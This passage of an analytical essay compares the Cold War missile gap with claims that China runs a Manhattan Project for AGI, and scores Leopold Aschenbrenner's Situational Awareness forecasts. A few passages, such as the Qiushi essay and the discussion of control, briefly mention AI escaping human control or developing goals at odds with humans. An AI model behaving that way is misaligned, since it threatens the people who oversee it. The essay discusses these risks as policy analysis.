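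In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder attributes threat inflation to narrow interest groups. An armed service or an industry that gains from military spending is organised and well informed, while the cost is spread thinly over everyone else. These groups support one another's programmes and justify the combined cost by exaggerating foreign threats. Snyder expects less of this in democracies than in states run by a few such groups, because the voters who bear the cost have some say.

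Chaim Kaufmann, in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), asks why open debate did not expose how weak the case was for invading Iraq in 2003. Part of his answer is that the White House controlled the intelligence and could release whatever helped its argument, while critics had nothing comparable to reply with.

Snyder's account fits how the forecasts ranked. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a later collection, finds that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so their low figures may have suited them too. But interests do not explain the size of the error. Neither the State Department nor the CIA bought missiles, yet the State Department leaned towards the high side in 1960 and the CIA was off by a factor of nearly 40. Secrecy, Sputnik and a wrong guess about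 one rocket misled both agencies.

The missile gap reverses Kaufmann's account, because in 1960 the president had the best information and played the threat down. Officials and senators who had seen part of the secret evidence exaggerated the threat, and they could use what they had seen against a government reluctant to disclose the rest. Privileged information helps anyone who can quote it selectively, whether in office or in opposition. Satellite photographs, rather than public debate, corrected the mistake, and the agencies at first kept those secret too.

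### What the build-up did to Soviet decisions

The United States kept building missiles after learning it was ahead. It is harder to determine whether this pushed the Soviet Union into a real race than to count the launchers.

The first Soviet growth was probably not a response to the Kennedy administration's programme. Launchers rose from 4 in mid-1961 to 38 in mid-1962 and 91 a year later, but most were for the smaller missiles that Soviet engineers had been developing since about 1958. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), US analysts estimated that preparing a site took around 18 months or more, so many of those launchers must have been ordered before the programme could have influenced anyone in Moscow.

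American analysts had foreseen that an American build-up could spur later Soviet growth. In February 1960 they wrote that as the United States built more missiles in protected sites, the number of missiles the Soviets needed to threaten them would rise steeply. In August they expected Soviet plans after 1961 to depend substantially on what the Americans built. Anyone who used these estimates to argue for a build-up was therefore relying on analysts who had also warned how the Soviets might respond to one.

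Belfield, drawing on Ellsberg, also blames the way the Americans revealed what they knew. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, signalled in a speech that the gap was a myth. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield describes the largest nuclear test in history, which the Soviets carried out nine days later, as part of their response, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. A link to Khrushchev's decision to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 is more plausible. Historians commonly count the American lead among his reasons, along with his wish to protect Fidel Castro's government.

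In a 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, acknowledged that with better information the United States would not have needed so large a force, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. This reflected badly on his own record, since he had run the American programme, but he was also arguing against a costly new missile defence.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that American forecasts after the missile gap had mostly been too low, which does not fit the claim that exaggeration keeps driving the race. Wohlstetter had himself helped raise the alarm in the 1950s, but anyone could check the forecasts he cited against the later counts.

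On this evidence, the missile gap claim probably made the race faster and more hostile but probably did not create it. The prediction that the Soviets would be far ahead by 1961 was wrong. Penkovskiy, who called the gap a hoax, still expected a large Soviet force. The American estimates do not show whether Soviet leaders would have settled for a small force if the Americans had, so it remains unproved that the claim was self-fulfilling.

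### Threats that Americans underrated

Two false alarms do not prove that race claims are usually false. Readers of Belfield's essay made this objection, and he agreed that he had chosen the cases as cautionary tales and had not tried to find out which kind of error is more common. He also mentions an error in the opposite direction. An American estimate held that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

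Before satellites, the United States missed almost every important Soviet breakthrough, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik, according to an introduction to research by David (2020). Analysts who had just missed those would naturally hesitate to conclude that a forest held no missiles because a photograph showed none. They overestimated the missile force partly because they were trying not to underestimate the Soviets again.

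Both errors could also occur in a single document. The September 1961 estimate cut the count of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to a handful and raised the forecast for medium-range missiles. A year earlier, the agencies had expected the medium-range force to level off at 250 launchers. They now counted 250–300 already in place, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe, and expected 350–450 by 1962 or 1963.

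## The claim that China has a Manhattan Project for AGI

In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the United States start such a project. Archives eventually settled similar questions about the German bomb and the Soviet missiles, but none has opened to settle whether the Chinese programme exists. Readers can still compare each claim with the evidence offered for it and with what China has visibly done.

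### What Altman told officials

Altman repeatedly claimed from 2017 onwards that China had a Manhattan Project for AGI, and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up, according to Landymore's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." He promised proof but never supplied it, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. Officials looked into the claim and found no evidence for it. One concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

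All of this rests on interviews, and neither summary names the official. Farrow and Marantz spoke with Altman and more than a hundred people close to him, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, but few of those people can have known what Altman said to intelligence officials. The later press accounts add no corroboration, because they all draw on the same article. Some also go further than the quotation. Landymore writes that the official concluded Altman had "made it all up", but a salesman may also repeat a rumour he half believes.

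Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post after an attack on his home, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman responds to ‘incendiary’ New Yorker article after attack on his home* (2026). Neither Landymore nor Kanchwala reports a response from him or OpenAI to the specific claim about a Chinese project.

The rumour may have grown from a real plan. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and people in American technology and defence noticed at once. But the plan did not describe a crash programme for AGI, and it was public, so officials did not need Altman to tell them about it.

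Altman's claim does badly on disclosed assumptions because he gave officials nothing to check. He was asking for billions of dollars, so he had an obvious interest in the claim and a strong reason to produce any evidence he had. That makes the lack of evidence more telling. He might have been protecting a contact in China, but he would have had little need to hide one from intelligence officers.

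Other people at OpenAI were discussing in the same year how rivalry between governments could bring in money. Greg Brockman, one of its leaders, considered playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps through a bidding war for OpenAI's technology, which staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, had suggested an international body to avoid an arms race. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation needs to fund the company, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". According to Landymore, the leaders dropped the plan some months later, after employees threatened to quit. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, so he may not be a neutral witness. If the account is right, people at OpenAI understood very early that a race could be profitable,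 but this does not show that Altman knew his claim about China was false.

### What the Commission's report contains

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put AGI at the top of its 2024 recommendations. It asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of the queue. The supporting chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), discusses Chinese AI in detail, but not a Chinese attempt to build AGI.

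The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed this out on the day of publication, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's nearly 800 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. That same day Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a story carried by ThePrint. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces. He did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. Lovely asked why so long a report included no solid evidence that China was racing, but did not claim to know that it wasn't.

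The chapter does contain evidence of ambition. When a Google program beat China's best Go player in May 2017, Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", and the plan to lead by 2030 followed two months later. State-led investment in the chip industry since 2014 had passed $150 billion. The government wanted to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. A government could do all of this to make its economy richer and less dependent on American suppliers, and those are the reasons the Commission gives.

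The chapter is mostly reassuring for Americans about how close China was. The United States led in most of what AI requires. Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman said Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind their American peers, though some analysts thought the best Chinese models had by then matched GPT-4. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models, and the head of Baidu complained that there were too many and that they wasted computing power. This is hard to reconcile with a Manhattan Project, which would have gathered the scarce chips in a few places.

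Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commissioners mention a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and call OpenAI a model. These mistakes are a reason to doubt their expertise in AI, but don't show that they are wrong about Beijing. Their definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than" humans but would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear whether matching humans would be enough, or at what point a crash programme to build AGI would stop.

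Lovely's reading of the 2017 plan is more open to argument. The plan set a target of one trillion yuan for China's AI industry in 2030, which Lovely converts to about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. One market forecast already expected the Chinese industry to reach $155 billion in 2030, out of $827 billion worldwide. Lovely infers that Beijing had ordinary industrial growth in mind, since AGI would presumably be worth far more. That inference is sensible, but a target from 2017 is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders want now.

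Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Lovely and added an account from Steve Hsu, whom Gwern describes as a long-time China hawk. Hsu had just met investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing, and reported no Chinese Manhattan Project and little appetite for one. The people he met were confident that China could copy any American breakthrough within a few years and make most of the money from it. Hsu had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, so his account deserves more weight than the same account from someone who always plays down the threat. Still, this is a second-hand report of one visitor's impressions, and nobody in a secret programme would have told him about it.

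Gwern also asked what the United States would do if it won the race. Other countries would then know AGI was possible and hurry to copy it, leaving the United States perhaps a year or two ahead. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, try to have rival systems banned, sell China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Gwern thought anyone who could not choose among such options had no reason to race. The Commission's chapter says leadership in AI could shift the global balance of power, but that claim does not explain how a short lead would become a lasting one.

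### The commissioners' defence

Two commissioners defended the recommendation to Axios (2025) in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's model startled Washington. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it, said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried less about weak regulation than about America being "asleep at the switch".

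Kuiken had a point, since American intelligence had missed important Soviet advances. But his argument called for America to race whether or not its intelligence agencies had yet found a Chinese project, so nothing anyone learned about China could count against it. General Groves had reasoned in much the same way about Germany in 1944. Uncertainty about whether China is racing is a good reason to fund better intelligence or stronger security at American laboratories, because those would do little harm if it turned out not to be. But China would see a publicly announced crash programme and might respond with one of its own.

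Axios also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken accepted that there were risks, but said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. Many people would agree, but his answer doesn't address whether any government could control AGI.

Some prominent Americans who had warned about Chinese competition opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a national commission that warned of China's progress in AI. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had contracts with the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". The two men and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that if America sought exclusive control of superintelligence, China could retaliate fiercely, possibly with a cyberattack,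 according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. Wang's opposition is more credible because his company might well have won work from such a project.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own researchers have since described a different contest in *Two Loops* (2026). They focus on China's open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and on the data that Chinese factories produce as they use AI. They warn that China could build an advantage this way even if export controls succeed in limiting its computing power for training. This is still a warning about China, but it concerns industry, and a Manhattan Project for AGI would do little to address it.

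### What Chinese companies and the state want

Several leading Chinese companies want to build AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article that is otherwise sceptical of the race story, acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said so. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Helberg's statement would be defensible if it were about these companies, but the Manhattan Project was a state programme, and the evidence about the Chinese state is different.

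The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is a plan to spread AI through industry in order to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean a widely useful tool rather than a machine that outperforms people at everything.

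That ambiguity affects one of the stronger pieces of evidence on the other side, China's 15th Five-Year Plan. The plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious wording from a government that has not settled on an approach. That seems right, but the government would be unlikely to include AGI in its main planning document if it had no interest in it.

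Critics of the race story also argue that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. This needs qualifying, because the state does pool some computing power, though it shares it among many users, whereas a Manhattan Project would reserve it for one. The Commission describes a national network, still under construction in 2024, that is meant to pool capacity from data centres across the country and allocate it. By June of that year the government had put about $6.2 billion into the wider data-centre project, and other investors more than $28 billion. At least 16 local governments had also pooled scarce advanced chips in large state-run centres and were giving companies vouchers for cheap time there. The national network could make it easier to concentrate computing power later.

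Chinese spending also seems far too low for an all-out race. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies were spending hundreds of billions on data centres. The comparison with Zhipu is rough, because a large company such as Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses, but the overall gap in spending is very large.

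What the gap shows about China's intentions is less clear. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, low spending is good evidence that China is behind, but much weaker evidence that it would hold back if it had the chips. The state's $150 billion for the chip industry could be the first stage of an AGI programme, as someone who believes in the race might argue, but the funding began in 2014, three years before the plan to lead in AI, and China needs chips for nearly everything it makes.

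Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will achieve it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. An observer who looks only for giant training runs could therefore miss serious work on AGI.

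### How independent the sceptics are

Many China specialists think the race claim is wrong. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) presents Beijing as focused on long-term development. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, writes that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. These writers deserve the same scrutiny as the commissioners. When the Commission quoted Triolo in 2024, he worked for a consultancy that advises companies doing business abroad, and such companies tend to prefer open trade. Transformer tells its readers that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

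They also rely on some of the same people. Lovely's article, Transformer's, the Commission's chapter and the post by jacquesthibs all cite Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as an authority, so fewer people have examined the evidence independently than the number of articles doubting the race suggests. In the sceptics' favour, nobody could check what Altman had heard, but much of what Sheehan interprets is public, so anyone who reads Chinese can check whether the AI+ Initiative mentions AGI.

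The Chinese military is also interested in AI, which is consistent with Triolo's point about civilian companies. The Commission reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined almost 2,000 contracts that the military awarded between April and November 2020 and found 119 that appeared to be directly related to AI. The largest group, 38%, was for autonomous vehicles, followed by intelligence and surveillance systems. These contracts are evidence that the military wants AI on the battlefield, but we can learn almost nothing from them about AGI, because they predate ChatGPT and concern particular tools.

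### The statements of 2026

Chinese officials have spoken more openly about extreme risks from AI during 2026. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, collected such remarks in July in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which quotes one speaker calling for the world to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same loss-of-control risks that researchers at Anthropic were warning about.

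On 16 November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing AI development. Four days later, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of their meeting adds little detail.

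A government that believes this warning has a reason for restraint, but it also accepts that superintelligence is possible, which it would have to do before deciding to race for it. So the essay makes Chinese caution more likely, a future Chinese programme somewhat more likely, and indifference less likely. The attitude Hsu described in 2024, that AGI was an American fantasy China could safely leave to others, fits Chinese official writing less well than it did.

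Statements like these are also easy to make. Lovely, who doubts the race claim, notes that world leaders have an incentive to exaggerate how cooperative they are. China's record on cooperation is mixed. In November 2023 it joined 28 other signatories, including the United States and the EU, in agreeing on a common approach to AI risks at a summit in Britain. The same month, according to the Commission, it did not support an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. A verified limit on the largest Chinese training runs, for example, would be stronger evidence than statements. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence together, so it has a reason to find Chinese statements promising.

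There is a little evidence that American race talk affects the debate over AI safety inside China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes how a race claim could become self-fulfilling. Triolo says the arms race already appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy, though the Chinese progress he cites could have happened anyway.

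On the public evidence up to November 2026, Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government, which has long wanted to lead in AI, has begun to take AGI seriously. There is no public evidence of a state crash programme. Rendall and colleagues were right to say that China was not "yet" bent on such a race, and that "yet" has become more important since the Five-Year Plan and the *Qiushi* essay.

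### What a secret programme could hide

As with the Soviet missiles, how much we can conclude from finding no evidence depends on how much China could hide. It could certainly conceal an order from its leaders, a new training method or the abilities of an unreleased model. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise. The equipment, electricity and people needed for an AGI project are harder to hide.

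China bought $42.5 billion of chip-making equipment abroad in 2023, more than any other country. Only about 1% of its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, were made in China. Foreign sellers and customs offices therefore know a good deal about what its factories can produce. But counting the chips inside China would miss those it rents. The Commission reports that in 2024 Reuters found Chinese state-linked organisations using restricted Nvidia chips through cloud services, including Amazon's. Renting also leaves records, but the cloud companies hold them.

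Chinese data centres used roughly 200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year when the Commission reported. A very large site drawing one gigawatt all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or just over 4% of that. Analysts expected the national total to grow by another 100 terawatt-hours by 2025, enough for eleven such sites, so a single site would not stand out in national statistics. Satellites could photograph the building and its power lines, but not show whether the computers inside were training an AGI or running an online shop, which makes a data centre much harder to interpret than a missile launcher.

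In 2022 only about 12% of the world's most elite AI researchers worked in China, though that was up from less than 3% three years earlier. A huge Chinese project would need many of these researchers, and colleagues abroad would probably notice if they stopped publishing or left their companies together.

Governments advertise many of their purchases, which is how CSET could count military contracts, but secret purchases would not appear in such a count. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes a pilot database and "watchboard" for following Chinese AI developments and possibly forecasting them, so some of this monitoring is practical from outside China.

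The missing traces are evidence against a programme, but weaker evidence than a list of four checks suggests, because China's success at hiding one trace is probably tied to its success at hiding the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst begins with a 20% chance that a programme exists and checks all four kinds of trace. A real programme has a 50% chance of concealing each one, and if there is no programme, the analyst has a 90% chance of seeing nothing suspicious in any of them. If each trace is concealed or exposed independently, a real programme would hide all four only about 6% of the time, and finding nothing would cut the estimate to about 2%. But if one security service either hides all four or fails at all four, a real programme would escape notice half the time, and the estimate would fall only to about 12%.

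The checks are also better evidence about the present than about next year. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent control 72% of China's domestic cloud market, so Beijing could assemble a great deal of computing power by ordering these three companies to provide it, without building anything. Their other customers would soon notice the shortage, but outsiders might get only a few months' warning.

A small team with a new method and rented chips could go undetected by all four checks, and it might matter a great deal if AGI turned out to be cheap to build, which is a reason to keep watching. But this possibility does not support Altman's and Helberg's claims, because a project small enough to leave no trace would not be on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and neither man gave any evidence of a project that large.

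## Situational Awareness, a 2024 forecast that called for a race

Unlike Altman and Helberg, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave outsiders an argument to test, in a 165-page essay. *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecast that AGI would arrive around 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards, and that the survival of the free world would depend on the United States getting there before China. The essay is full of dates and numbers, many of which could be checked by December 2026.

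Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on a team that looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI regarded this as a leak. The essay came out two months after his dismissal and reached people close to power. The notes to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how Washington might run such a project, link to it alongside the Commission's 2024 report and a post by Ivanka Trump.

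### From straight lines to superintelligence

The technical argument extends two trends. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were getting about three times as much out of the same hardware each year. Together, these trends give a roughly tenfold yearly increase in what he called effective compute, or 10,000-fold in four years. His best guess for the end of 2027 was higher, at 100,000-fold. Reaching that figure requires either spending that grows faster than the trend or counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training.

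He judged that a similar increase had separated GPT-2, which could barely count to five in 2019, from GPT-4, which beat most high-school students at their exams in 2023. Another jump of that size could take models to PhD level. A third source of progress, "unhobbling", meant removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting models use a computer or think for longer. GPT-4 could usefully reason for the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought, and he saw no deep obstacle to extending this to months. By 2027, he wrote, models might do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which was his definition of AGI.

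Few warnings about AI disclose their assumptions as fully as Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner gave his growth rates and said where they came from. He also said the forecast could fail because laboratories were running out of internet text to train on, and that there was "a very real chance things stall out".

The next step relies less on measurement. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he imagined a laboratory replacing its few hundred researchers with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones, which might make a decade of progress in algorithms in under a year. This estimate allows for steep diminishing returns, since a workforce 100,000 times larger would have to make progress only about ten times as fast. But nobody had seen automated researchers on this scale, so he had no trend to extend.

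### Why he wanted a lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compared a lead in superintelligence to the American advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. If superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, he argued, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. He thought such a lead would probably let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. After a fast enough intelligence explosion, he thought a lead of a few months might be enough.

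In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) probably did not yet appreciate what AGI would mean, and he did not say that China was already racing. He expected the party to come to appreciate it, and thought China could then catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. In the chapter on China he wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", but he still advised preparing for an all-out Chinese effort.

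The essay also contains a serious risk warning, which Aschenbrenner used as a reason to lead. He regarded control of systems much smarter than people as an unsolved problem, and feared that an intelligence explosion would leave little time to solve it. He argued that a country two years ahead could pause for six months, or move much of its computing power to safety research, and still be well in front, while a country two months ahead could not pause without risking its lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also argued for a lead, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces both arguments to the premise of a decisive advantage.

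Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see what it stood to lose by coming second, and could quickly break out of any agreement. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal only once America was clearly winning. Under the deal, China would accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

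### The forecasts scored

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models outpace many college graduates | 2025–26 | Met |
| Models master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science | Within one or two model generations | Met |
| Models can do all the work of an AI researcher | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Nvidia's yearly revenue passes $200 billion | 2025 | Met |
| World investment in AI reaches about $500 billion a year | 2026 | Met |
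| One big technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Apparently missed |
| The largest training cluster draws about 1 gigawatt | 2026 | Met |
| The largest training cluster draws about 10 gigawatts | 2028 | Not yet due, far behind |
| Electricity is the tightest limit on data centres | No date | Largely met |
| US electricity production grows by tens of percent | End of the decade | Not yet due |
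| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Too vague |
| The US has "some form of government AGI project" | 2027–28 | Not yet due, and vague |
| China makes an all-out effort to build AGI | No date | Too vague |

When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best model he cited scored about 60% on GPQA, against about 80% for people with PhDs in the relevant field. That September, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering could do much better, as he had predicted. In December, its successor, o3, scored about 88% on the test's hardest set of questions. His forecast deserves more credit than a general expectation of progress because he named the method. But he had just left OpenAI, and he acknowledged that San Francisco gossip was among his sources.

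Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI sets a high standard, and his forecast has a year left to run. Rendall and colleagues think an early stage of self-reinforcing progress has arguably begun, because coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. Aschenbrenner expected models that could work alone for weeks. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

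The investment forecasts, in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, were bolder. Financial analysts expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to take in perhaps $120–130 billion in 2025. Aschenbrenner said it would pass $200 billion, and in the financial year that ended in January 2026 it took in about $216 billion. This kind of success counts in a forecaster's favor under Goldman's test, because professionals with money at stake had publicly expected lower revenue.

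Total spending also grew at least as fast as he expected. He thought the world total could exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027. Phillips-Robins et al., in *The Compute Coalition*, cite an April 2026 CNBC report that big technology companies' capital spending alone would pass that mark in 2027. For 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to $740 billion, according to company plans reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Some of that is not for AI, but many other companies also invest in AI. Revenue has lagged behind his forecast. He reached the $100 billion figure by "very naively" extending a short trend, and no big technology company appears to have met it on time.

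The largest data centre drew 946 megawatts in June 2026, and another was due to reach 1,037 in October, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*. That is almost exactly the gigawatt that *Situational Awareness* forecast, but its figure for 2028 looks much too high. On its trend, the largest site should grow about fourfold between October 2026 and January 2028. Epoch AI expects growth of about 60%, to 1,676 megawatts, which is a sixth of the 2028 forecast. Companies may train one model across several sites, a possibility the paper mentioned, so the size of the largest site may matter less than it assumed.

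Aschenbrenner was broadly right that electricity would hold up data center construction. Phillips-Robins et al. found that companies deciding where to build care most about how soon a site can get power, ahead of energy costs and tax incentives. But he called the barriers to American construction "entirely self-made", meaning mainly permits, regulation and climate commitments. SemiAnalysis' *US grid constraints towards 40GW* describes utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and then postpone delivery to 2029 because they cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. Looser rules would not quickly end that shortage. For total US electricity production to grow 20% between 2024 and 2030, it would have to rise about 3% a year, after rising barely 5% over the previous decade.

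### Security, governments and China

Aschenbrenner forecast that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", and that deadline has passed. He did not say which breakthroughs he meant or how anyone would know, and successful spying leaves little public evidence. The worry was reasonable. US prosecutors had recently charged a Chinese engineer with stealing AI secrets from Google, and Amodei has called Chinese industrial espionage a primary concern, according to War on the Rocks (2025). A RAND report explains why such secrets are hard to keep. A laboratory can lock up a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, but the laboratory's methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

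He thought that without American secrets, China would get stuck when training data ran short. But in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek published its own recipe for training a model to reason at length, which counts against this part of his reasoning. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' output, but that would be different from stealing its methods. If Chinese researchers can work out the main ideas on their own, better security will preserve less of a lead than he hoped.

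Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state-run project, in *The Project*, can be read loosely or strictly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examined what a government takeover might look like at a time when AI development was still mainly private and lightly overseen. The leading American laboratories were still companies in December 2026. In November 2025, however, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI for research in the national laboratories, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. A generous reader could count this as "some form" of government AGI project, though a strict one would object that it does not set out to build AGI. Aschenbrenner also wanted such a project, so if one appears, his essay may be one of the causes.

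The US government has not acted as he expected in other ways. He wanted it to close off American AI to China, but the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States itself has not consistently been racing. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later assessment of the essay, likewise finds that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response he expected.

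The forecast's claims about China are harder to score because they describe what Beijing would do "if and when" it woke up to AGI. By late 2026 the Chinese government was paying more attention to AGI, but there was no public evidence of a crash programme. Situational Awareness also said China could well outbuild the United States on the largest clusters. So far the sites at the top of Epoch AI's list are American, although a secret Chinese site would not appear there.

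### How far the technical record carries

When the essay appeared, some critics challenged its technical claims. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Those technical claims have since held up better than the rest of the essay, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also rates the essay's forecasts of computing and energy above its political ones.

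This is partly because of the evidence he had. He had more than a decade of measurements of computing power. His case for the military value of superintelligence rested on an analogy with a war in which one army had better tanks, sensors and aircraft. His case about Chinese intentions rested on the Party's record of repression, which is good evidence of how the Party might use superintelligence but little evidence of whether it was trying to build it.

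Suppose a reader thought in 2024 that there was a 20% chance of a secret Chinese crash programme. AI investment then passed $500 billion a year, as Aschenbrenner had forecast. American companies would have spent about as much whether or not the programme existed, so the reader's estimate should stay near 20%. The accurate investment forecast is good evidence that Aschenbrenner understands the AI industry and should make his next forecast about data centres more believable.

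The one real connection between the two halves of *Situational Awareness* is its prediction that large leaps in AI would lead Beijing to see AGI as a matter of national power. The leaps came and Chinese official interest grew, so the prediction deserves some credit. But such interest can lead to caution, as in the *Qiushi* essay, as well as to a race.

### A fund that bets on the forecast

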